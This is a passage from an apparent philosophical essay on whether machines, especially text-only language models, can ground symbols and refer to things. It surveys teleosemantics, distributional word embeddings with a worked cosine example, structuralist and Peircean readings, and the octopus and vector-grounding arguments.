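They think the proposal satisfies the condition because it does not depend on the action's purpose. FOTOC enters the same state and uses the same symbol whether it turns left to avoid a chair, at random or by mistake. Even behaviour that looks purposeful need not involve meaning. Sunflowers, for example, turn towards the sun because certain cells pump potassium ions into nearby tissue.

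Machine 2 still has to learn to use its symbols consistently, since the earliest agents would sometimes pair one state with several symbols. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that Hebb's rule, by which connections grow stronger with use, would make the most frequent pairing dominant. The rule would spread through evolution if agents that followed it got more energy from some parts of the environment. Later the agents could come to share words. If one signals during a predator's attack, those that respond by hiding survive more often and learn to connect the signal with their own internal state.

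Taddeo and Floridi stress that the environment, not a central formula, selects here. But if the evolution is simulated, someone has to decide which behaviour earns energy, and they made that same objection to Sun. Nobody has to decide if the evolution happens in nature, but Sun could give the same answer.

### Symbols that cannot be wrong

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka objects that FOTOC's symbols cannot misrepresent anything. Suppose a fault puts machine 1 into its left-turn state while the robot is standing still. If the symbol means that state, it is correct because machine 1 is in that state, even though the robot is not turning left. Bielecka also finds the link between symbols and states too loose and the notion of action defective, and she denies that the proposal satisfies its own condition. She still considers it one of the best-developed attempts to solve the problem.

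She adds that the proposal gives the symbols no role, so they are useless to the robot and it is unclear why the robot should ground them. The story about predators does give them a role, because an agent that misunderstands a warning may die. However, Taddeo and Floridi insist that the agents ground their symbols before they communicate, so on their view using the symbols in warnings contributes nothing to their original meaning.

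Müller turns the problem into a dilemma. If FOTOC has no goals, none of its pairings is better than another, and it has no more meaning than a sunflower. If it does have goals, they are either innate or supplied from outside, but Taddeo and Floridi rejected KISMET and other systems for having built-in standards of success.

Müller's own reasoning suggests that the third clause could allow an agent to have goals. He regards goals as necessary for meaning but not sufficient, and says that plants have goals without having any semantics, so a goal is not in itself a semantic resource. But Taddeo and Floridi could accept this only by reconsidering their verdicts on Mayo and Sun, whose agents they faulted for relying on tasks and goals.

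The condition also seems to exclude the most natural account of how meaning arose. Animals looking for food and shelter might develop signals for the things they care about, as Müller suggests, but this would take many generations. Later animals would then be born with semantic abilities, which the first clause forbids.

### Easy and hard grounding

Müller distinguishes an easy grounding problem from a hard one, following a distinction David Chalmers drew for consciousness. Chalmers separated explaining what people can do when they are aware of something, such as report it or attend to it, from explaining why any of this comes with experience. Müller's easy problem is to explain what meaning enables an agent to do, and his hard problem is to explain how physical processes produce meaning at all.

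Müller treats the experience of understanding as an elementary part of understanding, so the hard grounding problem includes the problem of consciousness. If that problem turns out to be badly formed, the hard grounding problem may be too. He suspects that the zero semantic commitment condition leaves Taddeo and Floridi with a problem at least as difficult.

The link to consciousness is less secure than Müller suggests. Harnad allows for a robot with grounded symbols and no feelings. An experience of understanding also does not explain why a thought is about horses and not cows, since someone can feel certain while looking at the wrong animal. Neither of Müller's problems isolates the question of what makes a state right or wrong about the world. Other philosophers have tried to answer that question with facts about causes and biological history.

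### The horse-detector and the cow

On the simplest view, a state in an animal's head means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory. More exactly, on this theory a state represents a horse if and only if nothing but the presence of a horse ever causes it.

Suppose an animal has a horse-detector, and one dark night it fires at a cow. On the crude theory, because a cow caused the state, the state meant something like "horse or cow on a dark night" rather than "horse", and the detector was right. Every apparent mistake would turn out to be correct for the same reason. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. Christiansen and Chater raised the same difficulty for Harnad, using the example of a person and a pattern of shadows.

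Fodor's own answer is the asymmetric dependency theory, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On this theory, the state means "horse" if cows trigger it only because horses do. If horses no longer triggered it, cows would not either, but if cows no longer triggered it, horses still would. The theory works well for a person who has learned what horses are and then mistakes a cow for one. It works less well for a simple detector that responds to an outline, because horses and cows both trigger it through their outlines, and neither effect depends on the other.

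### What a state is for

Fred Dretske explained error in terms of function. In his sense, a state indicates a horse only if a horse is there and the state, under suitable background conditions, makes this certain, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged gland that no longer secretes its hormone still has the function of secreting it. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If an animal has a horse-detector because earlier ones indicated horses, then a detector that fires at a cow fails to perform its function, and the animal misrepresents the cow as a horse.

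This is a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state represents what it was selected to carry information about or to help its users deal with. Selection can mean evolution, but many of these theories also count learning, which keeps some habits and eliminates others. The theory can't rely on a designer's intentions, because an intention is already about something, and so the explanation would assume the kind of meaning it is supposed to explain.

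Dretske noticed that it is hard to say whether certain marine bacteria can be in error. The bacteria avoid oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets that line up with the magnetic field and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection favoured both, because the magnets guide the bacteria to the sediment by way of the field.

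Dretske's first solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. No fixed list of nearer signals would then cover everything its state responds to. But this seems to rule out representation by inborn senses, and he later dropped it as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to the user of a representation. She distinguishes a producer, which sends a signal, from a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive when there was danger at that time and place, so the slap means that there is danger here and now. A beaver that slaps at a floating log gives a false alarm. Most slaps could even be false, as long as diving helped often enough in the past for beavers to keep responding. Dretske's account of indication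 rules this out, because a signal indicates danger only if it makes danger certain.

Vervet monkeys have different calls for different predators, and they climb trees, look up or look down depending on the call. David Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that these responses determine what the calls represent. A call is true when the response it produces would help the monkeys survive, so the call that makes them look up is true when an eagle is nearby. Like Peirce in his later work, Papineau and Millikan explain a sign partly by what it leads its interpreters to do. They add that a history of selection determines which of those effects count.

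In both examples one animal signals to another, but Millikan also applies the same account within a single animal, where the visual system can be the producer and the system that controls the muscles can be the consumer.

### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. This is usually a fly, which the frog eats. When the frog's visual system detects such a thing, what does the resulting brain state represent?

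For Millikan, the consumer of the state is the mechanism that controls the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, because that is what such mechanisms did for the frogs that left offspring. They succeeded in the usual way only when the tongue landed on food, so the state means "frog food here". The frog cannot see that something is nutritious, but Millikan denies that a state must mean the property that triggers it.

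Karen Neander reaches a different answer by starting with the producer. Evolution can select a visual system only for sensitivities the system has. The frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition, but it responds to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents them. The system also responds to patterns of light on the retina. Neander excludes these because the system was selected to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

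Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez favour something like "fly", the natural kind that explains why the visible features and the nutrition often occur together. The three answers differ on when the frog is wrong. A frog with a damaged brain, for instance, may try to catch an experimenter's hand.

| What the state means | Moving air-gun pellet | Small, dark, edible beetle | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
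| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Frog food | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |
| Fly | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between such answers. Suppose that every fly in the frog's pond is a small, dark moving thing, and that nothing else there is. Snapping at flies is then the same as snapping at small, dark moving things, and both descriptions explain the frog's survival equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the rival reading that the frog's eye signals the position of black dots, and that snapping at black dots happens to get the frog flies.

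Neander pointed out that the problem remains even if some small, dark things are inedible. The frog's detector responds to certain features, which helps the frog catch things, which feeds it, which helps it reproduce. The detector was selected for this whole chain of effects, so its function alone does not determine which link is the meaning.

Neander and Millikan can each reply that their theory picks out one link, but they pick different ones, and each choice has a problem. Paul Pietroski illustrated the problem for Millikan with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets the kimu detect red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in the kimu means that there are no snorf around. Yet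 if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk up to it. Millikan accepts this consequence and distinguishes what a state represents from what triggers it. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer that the kimu see red, but it applies only to perception and leaves open how anyone could represent tomorrow, since future events don't cause present thoughts.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that earlier accounts fail to solve the problem and offers another version of teleosemantics meant to solve it. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, sees no harm in leaving the frog's meaning indeterminate. That seems acceptable for the frog, which never does anything to distinguish flies from pellets. It would be a serious fault if human meaning were also left indeterminate, because people can look more closely, find that the black dot is a pellet and conclude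 that they were wrong.

### Swampman

The other well-known objection concerns history. In a thought experiment from Donald Davidson (1987), a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical copy of Davidson in a swamp. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, and friends notice no difference. But Swampman's parts have no history of selection, so they have no functions. On most versions of teleosemantics, it therefore has no beliefs or perceptions, and it isn't thinking of horses when it says "horse".

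Many people find this absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* includes an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories, and Swampman was the most important reason they gave for not accepting teleosemantics.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. People once found it easy to imagine water that was not H2O, but water turned out to be H2O, so what they imagined was impossible. If having content turns out to consist in having the right history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible in the same way. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what thoughts consist of in the actual world, so a merely possible creature is not a counterexample. Peter Schulte objects that a theory reducing thought to selection cannot also allow thought without selection.

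Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, takes a position between the two intuitions. Swampman's states have no content at first but can acquire it once the right kind of cause explains why they persist. Konderak said much the same of a newly made replica, whose words would come to refer after it had spent some time in the world. This view keeps what is plausible in teleosemantics, since a state's effects can explain why it persists even if they never shaped any ancestors. It still implies that Swampman's first sentence is meaningless, but that is easier to accept than the claim that everything he ever says is meaningless.

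Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is to do whatever would now contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of the trait's history. On this view, Swampman has thoughts from the start, although critics have attacked this account of function.

### How strict should the standard be?

The zero semantic commitment condition is too strict because it requires an agent to produce meaning without inheriting or borrowing any of it, and no child does that. Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal is too lax about what counts as meaning. If an internal state is enough, then a lift that stores a different code for each floor has meanings, even though its codes could never be wrong about anything.

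According to teleosemantics, meaning is a relation, favoured by selection, between a state and the world. An agent can inherit or learn this relation, but it must be able to get things wrong. This is the better requirement, though too many things may meet it. Tyler Burge complains that such theories attribute representations to bacteria and plants, even though representation explains nothing about them that chemistry does not. On Millikan's theory, arguably every living thing has representations, including the sunflower that Taddeo and Floridi used as an example of behaviour without meaning.

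Defenders have responded by adding conditions. Nicholas Shea requires, among other things, that a system produce the same result from a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to changes in temperature fails this test, but one that also responds to changes in light can pass it. Schulte suggests requiring perceptual constancy, the ability to register an object's size or colour as unchanged when its distance or the lighting changes. This would exclude bacteria and give a reason to say that a perceptual state is about the object rather than the light reaching the eye.

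*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* sets a much looser standard, on which grounding is a practical task that algorithms need to solve only to some extent. Its example is a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is nearly useless by itself, but adding a short text in both Linear A and English makes all its information available. This standard is a sensible measure of whether symbols are useful, but it doesn't show whose meanings they carry, because the short text helps only a reader who already understands English.

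None of these standards yet accounts well for words like "democracy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such concepts are the most serious objection to teleosemantics, though every other naturalistic theory has the same trouble. Millikan answers with the example of an octopus, whose skin has the function of matching whatever is behind it. When an octopus settles on a background that no octopus has met before, its new pattern has the function of matching that background. A learning mechanism could likewise give new states new functions, such as recognising one particular face. This explains how a state can represent something that played no part in evolution, but understanding democracy takes much more than recognising a face.

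For machines, the important question is where a function comes from. If a detector's function is to spot horses only because an engineer intended it, its meaning derives from the engineer. But the function might belong to the machine if the machine keeps a state because that state has worked, as an animal keeps a successful habit. Philosophers have begun to ask whether training selects the states of language models in this way.

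## Do language models show that meaning is only relations between signs?

A model trained only on text learns how words relate to one another, and this is enough for it to hold a conversation. Several theorists take its success as support for Saussure, who held that a sign's value depends on the other signs in its language. Relations between words carry far more information than the dictionary argument suggested. But they are not enough to make "horse" mean horses, because the same pattern of relations fits more than one assignment of words to things.

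### How a model places a word

The method rests on the distributional hypothesis, which the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), the hypothesis is that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. In 1957 the English linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Like Saussure, Harris and Firth studied a word through its relations to other words, but they looked for those relations in samples of actual speech and writing, which Saussure would have called parole.

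Researchers later turned contexts into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a computer can compare. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who helped create one early method, argued in 1997 that a general statistical procedure could learn words on the scale of a child's growing vocabulary.

An embedding is a vector that represents a word or passage, and those with similar uses have vectors that lie close together. The simplest way to make one is to count nearby words. Since 2013, when the program word2vec appeared, most researchers have instead trained a neural network to predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how this works in a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a vector. It uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability of every possible next token.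 Training then compares this estimate with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's numbers to make that token more probable in that context. "Horse" and "pony" appear in similar contexts, so the adjustments bring their vectors close together, even though neither word is labelled as an animal.

Word2vec gives "scale" a single vector that combines its senses in music, fish and maps. A language model also computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, which *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) calls a contextual embedding. "Scale" therefore gets different vectors in a sentence about a piano and a sentence about a trout, which makes multiple word senses less of a problem than they were for the dictionary graphs.

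*Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) points out that people read the hypothesis in a weaker and a stronger way. On the weaker reading, a word's contexts are evidence of its meaning, as tracks are evidence of an animal. On the stronger reading, the pattern of use is the meaning. An engineer needs only the weaker reading, and *Machines of Meaning* (2024) warns that being able to represent patterns of use does not establish the stronger one.

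### Four words and their contexts

Suppose someone counts how often four words occur near four others in a small collection of text. The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | gallop | herd | drink | weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| zebra | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| hot | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| cold | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a crude embedding. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two rows. With counts, it is 1 if two words have their contexts in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. To calculate it, multiply the two rows entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the rows' lengths:

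```
length of horse      = √(6² + 3² + 2² + 0²) = 7
length of zebra      = √(3² + 6² + 2² + 0²) = 7
cosine(horse, zebra) = (6×3 + 3×6 + 2×2 + 0×0) / (7×7)
                     = 40/49 = 0.82
```

The same calculation for every pair gives this table:

| | horse | zebra | hot | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| zebra | 0.82 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| hot | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.96 |
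| cold | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 1 |

The numbers separate the animal words from the temperature words without any labels. But the most similar pair is "hot" and "cold", which are opposites. People use both words to describe the same drinks and the same weather, and the cosine measures only how similar the words' contexts are.

This is a limit of cosine similarity more than of relations in general. Researchers can treat the direction from "cold" to "hot" as a scale and see where other words fall on it. In word2vec's best-known result, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Language models capture much more than word vectors do, and can explain that hot and cold are opposites.

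The position of a vector means nothing by itself. Swapping the "gallop" and "herd" columns for every word would leave all the cosines the same. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, note that training the same algorithm twice on the same data produces different vectors for "cat", because each run starts from random numbers. But a simple transformation turns one whole set of vectors into the other. They conclude that a vector carries semantic information only through its relations to the other vectors.

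### The structuralist reading

That conclusion sounds much like Saussure's "differences without positive terms". Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, argues that word embeddings rest on a structuralist picture of language. Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, extends Gastaldi's argument to language models in the book *Language Machines* (2025).

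In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby explains that on the structuralist view the whole system of signs comes first, and a word's ability to designate a rock or somebody's mother comes from that system. Training seems to follow the same order, because it compresses a mass of text into one model before anyone asks about a rock. Because models do not keep training during conversations, a user consults a cross-section of the language at a recent date. Weatherby sees a parallel here with Saussure, who thought that the present state of a language reveals more about its values than its history does.

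Weatherby also argues that because people can't reliably tell a model's text from a person's, the models have "basically captured language along its most essential axis". People's failure to tell the texts apart is good evidence that the models have learned how signs combine, but weaker evidence that meaning consists in those combinations, because the answers from Searle's Chinese room would pass the same test. Weatherby does not claim that the models have captured intelligence, and doubts that intelligence is a coherent idea.

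The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes further in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026). Barenholtz imagines clay tablets in an unknown script and a program that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. A language model predicts our own writing in the same way. It places "red" in relation to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", but there is "no content at the address". Since such a system can learn to talk, Barenholtz concludes that words are not grounded in the world and that their meaning lies in the further language, imagery and coordinated action they generate.

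This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The models show that a system can continue a text without any contact with what the text is about, but not that people could have written the text without such contact. "Red" occurs near "blood" partly because people have seen blood. John Bishop, a reader commenting on Barenholtz's essay, similarly argues that the linguist Roy Harris would see the predictive structure as belonging to an archive and not to language itself. Barenholtz's account also includes imagery and action, so it is not really a theory of relations between signs alone.

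### Where the models depart from Saussure

Saussure's signs include concepts in speakers' minds, but an embedding is based only on comparisons between words. A structuralist could answer that concepts are nothing but differences, so a word's vector is its signified. That theory would be consistent, but it is not quite Saussure's, because he pairs differences among sounds with differences among ideas, while the vectors come only from which written forms occur together.

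Saussure's langue also belongs to a whole community, whereas a language model is one company's product, trained on a record of parole. The company can adjust the model at any time. Weatherby concedes that concerns such as "safety" fit poorly with the model's linguistic core.

Some philosophers who explain meaning through relations don't limit it to relations between words either. In *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Weatherby's book on the blog deontologistics, Pete Wolfendale defends inferentialism, which explains a word's meaning by what it contributes to reasoning with whole sentences. Someone who understands "tiger" must know that a tiger is an animal, but a blind biologist might understand the word without being able to recognise a tiger by sight. Inferentialists explain meaning mostly through relations between sentences, but they also include moves from perception into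 language, such as looking out of the window and saying that it's raining, and from language into action, such as picking up an umbrella.

### Where are the index and the interpretant?

Scholars who start from Peirce ask what supplies the object and the interpretant of a language model's signs. Picca (2025) argues in *Not Minds, but Signs* that a model produces representamens without access to their objects. Picca compares its output to Luciano Berio's *Sequenza I*, which Umberto Eco called an "open work" because the score allows many different performances. A model's text likewise offers possible meanings that readers develop. The interpretant arises in the exchange between the prompt, the text and the reader, not in the machine alone.

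*The Semiotic Channel Principle* (2025), also by Picca, proposes a way to measure part of this exchange. It measures the richness of a model's output by its entropy, roughly how varied and unpredictable the output is, and its "decipherability" by how much a message reveals about the way people will interpret it. A false sentence that everyone reads the same way could score well on decipherability, so the measure tests whether an interpretation is stable, not whether the text is right about its object.

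In *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025) locate an interpretant in the model. In their analysis, the prompt is the representamen, and its object is the user's intention together with whatever the prompt is about. The interpretant is the model's response, including the processing that produces it. The response then becomes a new representamen for the user, who may rephrase the prompt. They accept that the model works by statistical pattern matching and has no conscious understanding.

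Peirce's definition allows this, because an interpretant need not be a conscious thought. But it must be an effect that the object has through the sign, and Thellefsen and colleagues' examples differ in this respect. When a user asks the model to correct "He go to school every day", the object is the sentence itself, which the model receives. When a user asks about the moon's effect on the tides, the object is the moon, but the model has received only what people wrote about it.

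An example in *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) shows the same difference. An agent perceives smoke and produces the interpretant "There is fire!" A language model could write that sentence in response to the word "smoke", but people can write "smoke" when nothing is burning.

*Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that generative models do work with indices. Classical AI gave its symbols meanings by convention, but the paper locates a generative model's meanings in the directions of a high-dimensional space, in "whereto" instead of "where". This stretches Peirce's term "index". The direction from "cold" to "hot" leads only to another vector, whereas a weathercock points as it does because the wind turns it. By Peirce's standard, an embedding is better described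 as an index of people's writing habits, because those habits shaped it. If people began to write about saddles whenever they mentioned zebras, a model trained on their writing would have different vectors.

This fits *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), which places the model between a vast archive of human writing and the people who interpret, check and use its output. On this view, meaning belongs to continuing human practices and not to an isolated text or mind. This is a plausible description of today's chatbots, but it does not answer Harnad's question of whether a machine could ever interpret the signs for itself.

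### Swapping the horse and the zebra

Suppose someone replaces the words in the cosine table with the tokens A, B, C and D. A reader who knows that the tokens stand for horses, zebras, heat and cold, and that A and B are the animals, still can't tell whether A stands for horses or zebras. A and B each have a cosine of 0.82 with the other, 0.23 with C and 0.17 with D, so swapping them leaves the table unchanged.

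A fifth word can remove this ambiguity. If "saddle" occurs five times near "gallop" and never near "herd", "drink" or "weather", its cosine is 0.86 with "horse" and 0.43 with "zebra", so swapping the animals would now change the table. A real language has many thousands of words, so perhaps only one assignment of words to things fits all the relations between the words.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for this kind of reasoning in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related and not what they are like in themselves. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we name, because a relation can be just a list of which members go together. For example, we can pair the five words in any order with a teapot, a bridge, a comet, a sonnet and a sneeze, and define two of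 these things as "akin" to the degree given by the cosine of their words. The table then describes the five things perfectly, but it reveals only how many there are.

Hilary Putnam later applied a similar argument to the truth of whole sentences. Suppose a field contains a horse called Daisy, who is wearing a saddle, and a zebra called Zack, who is not. A second reading swaps the two animals throughout:

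| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "horse" | Daisy | Zack |
| "zebra" | Zack | Daisy |
| "wears a saddle" | Daisy | Zack |

Both readings make "A horse wears a saddle" true and "A zebra wears a saddle" false. Putnam proved more generally that we can change what some words refer to and keep every sentence's truth value, as long as we reinterpret other words to match. "Saddle" therefore doesn't settle what "horse" refers to, because we can reinterpret "saddle" too. Adding more text doesn't help, since we can reinterpret the new words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, likewise stress that any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations, and argue that choosing among them requires speakers' intentions.

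### Could only one assignment fit?

The swapped reading of "wears a saddle" is odd, since it applies to Zack only because of what Daisy is wearing. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what words refer to. If relations between words must match natural relations between things rather than arbitrary lists, a rich enough structure might fit the world in only one way.

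Translation offers some support for the view that meaning is only relations between signs. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) assumes that the distance between "monday" and "week" in English is similar to the distance between *lundi* and *semaine* in French, and researchers have used such similarities to match vocabularies without a dictionary. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) acknowledges that the similarity is only approximate, but this kind of matching depends on it.

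This answers the worry that too many assignments would fit in practice. It doesn't fully answer Newman and Putnam, because the researchers chose to compare distances in one language with distances in the other, and the English vectors didn't determine that choice. Something must similarly determine which relations in the world the vectors have to match. Lewis thought that the world's own divisions determine this, whereas Putnam regarded any such requirement as more theory, whose words can also be reinterpreted. Lewis's answer seems better, since a requirement can hold whether or not anyone states it. But it adds a fact about the world to the relations between signs, so accepting it means giving up the claim that those relations are enough.

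Speakers can give a simpler answer about their own language. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses the philosopher Charles Parsons's view that such questions end in "acquiescence in our mother tongue". An English speaker says that "horse" refers to horses and has no more basic language in which to justify the claim. This may satisfy the speaker, but it does not settle whether a model has a language of its own or only produces sentences in ours.

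According to *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2025), Putnam later held that an indexical element helps fix reference. Once people have pointed to Daisy and called her a horse, there is a reason to prefer the ordinary reading to the swapped one, because the pointing involved Daisy herself. Peirce had already given indices the same role.

A model trained only on text has never pointed to a horse, but many of the people who wrote the text have. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) accepts that inferences between words are not enough to determine reference, and asks whether a model belongs to the community whose use of a word traces back to the thing it names. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) treats relations between words as the medium through which a model could inherit reference from human writers, not as a substitute for reference.

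## Can the words of a model trained only on text refer to things?

Everyone in this debate accepts that a language model trained only on text learned the word "horse" from people who had dealt with horses. They disagree about whether the word can refer to horses when the model uses it. One philosopher argues that the problem rests on a mistaken theory of mind and meaning.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

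In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from text alone. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. No system can learn from form alone what the form relates to.

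They concluded, in a line that Rhee quotes, that such a system "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

*Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) retells the thought experiment that supports this conclusion. Two English speakers, each alone on an island, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them, though it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

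Bender and Koller predicted that an emergency would expose the octopus. If an islander attacked by a bear begged for advice on fighting it off with a couple of sticks, the octopus would have nothing useful to say. They expected it to fail in the same way if asked how to build a coconut catapult.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to requests of this kind, contrary to the prediction. Gubelmann adds that the bear was a poor test anyway, because very few people could give expert advice on bears and nobody concludes that the rest don't understand English. He also imagines two more islanders who have become experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could give good advice too, so on this view it needed more text rather than a different kind of input.

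Bender and Koller could object that the request would then no longer be new to the octopus. That is a fair objection in the bear example, but a model's training text doesn't have to contain a finished answer. The model can combine what people have written about levers, rope and coconuts into instructions for a coconut catapult.

The failed prediction does not refute the argument. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the islanders may never notice the change, and many readers will still feel that the octopus's word "coconut" means nothing. But a defender of the argument can no longer cite bad answers as evidence and has to show that the premises are true. Most replies attack the second premise, that text is only form.

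### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé accept that the text is full of meaning but deny that the meaning becomes the model's own. They hold that people ground their words by perceiving things, handling them, and answering to other speakers for what they say. A text-only model does none of this. They argue that its success can be explained by patterns in the writing of people whose words are grounded, so there is no reason to credit the model with any grounding. They conclude that language models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it.

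They compare two routes from a question to an answer. On the human route, someone with a question consults what people have written and interprets it, which yields a set of claims about the world. On the model route, the same person types a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string, which also yields a set of claims. The model's answer is sound if

```
P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)
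```

Here h is the person's situation, including the question and what the person already knows. P_AI(h) is the set of claims the person gets from the model, and P_human(h) is the set a well-informed person could get from reliable texts. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the left set is also in the right set.

Suppose Alice asks what goes into photosynthesis, and the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. If the model answers "light and carbon dioxide", its answer is incomplete but sound. If it answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil", it has hallucinated, because the human route does not give soil.

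The formula compares the model's output with human texts, not the world, so a model that repeats a mistake in those texts does not count as hallucinating. A correct answer can also count as a failure. The payments company Klarna had a customer-service chatbot that would answer programming questions, and Floridi and colleagues count this as a failure even when the code was correct, because nothing in the company's documents supported the answer.

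This is a useful definition of reliability, but it does not show whether the model's words refer. The conclusion that they do not comes from the diagram around the formula, in which an arrow labelled "experience" connects people to the world and no such arrow starts from the model. The diagram also assigns the interpretation of the output to the user. Someone who thought the model's words refer would draw the arrows differently, so the diagram illustrates the premises but is not evidence for them.

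Floridi and colleagues also claim that hallucinations are inevitable because a model cannot check a sentence about Paris against the city itself, but their own definition does not imply this. Under that definition, a refusal is sound because it makes no claims and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a model that refused every question would never hallucinate. Many people who know Paris only from books cannot check against the city either, yet they usually get its location right.

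Floridi and colleagues make a better argument, which is that a model never moves from quoting words to using them. Someone who says that snow is white is talking about snow, not about the sentence "snow is white". On their account, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, and produces new combinations of such quotations. A child who has never been to Paris may also learn this fact mostly by reading the sentence, but has dealt with other cities, or at least with streets and houses.

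Harnad focuses on this difference in his reply, also from December 2025. In *Language Writ Large*, published in a journal earlier that year, he had already called ChatGPT's words ungrounded. He agrees with Floridi and colleagues about that, but he thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word and says the models are cheating.

Harnad uses "direct grounding" for learning by trial and error, as his mushroom foragers did. Indirect grounding is learning a word from a description, as with "zebra", and it depends on words the learner has already grounded. Someone reading about Napoleon, for example, can draw on earlier experience with people, horses and hats. A text-only model has no such experience, so Harnad concludes that it cannot ground words even indirectly. It can still help a person ground them indirectly, as a printed dictionary can.

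He also thinks an arrow for "experience" is too weak a requirement, because a system must be able to act on things as well as receive inputs and name them. He thinks Turing did not foresee that a machine might have access to nearly everything people have written, and that Turing would have dismissed such a machine's success in conversation as the result of "crib notes".

This is a good answer to the claim that models are like people because people also talk about things they have never encountered. But cheating on a test of human-like thought doesn't rule out referring to things. If a pupil copies "Paris" from a neighbour's exam, the answer still refers to Paris. Harnad could reply that it does so only because the pupil has grounded other words, but the other side disputes that a speaker needs any grounded words to refer.

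### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-only model can have states that refer. They first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023, and the final version appeared in February 2026. The problem in its title is how the vectors inside a model could be about anything outside language, independently of how people interpret them. Their solution applies teleosemantics to language models:

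1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training has kept the state because it carries that information.
2. The states of a language model can carry information about the world by way of text.
3. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, can keep states because they carry such information.

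So some of the model's states refer to things. If those states also help produce its sentences, the sentences have meaning of their own.

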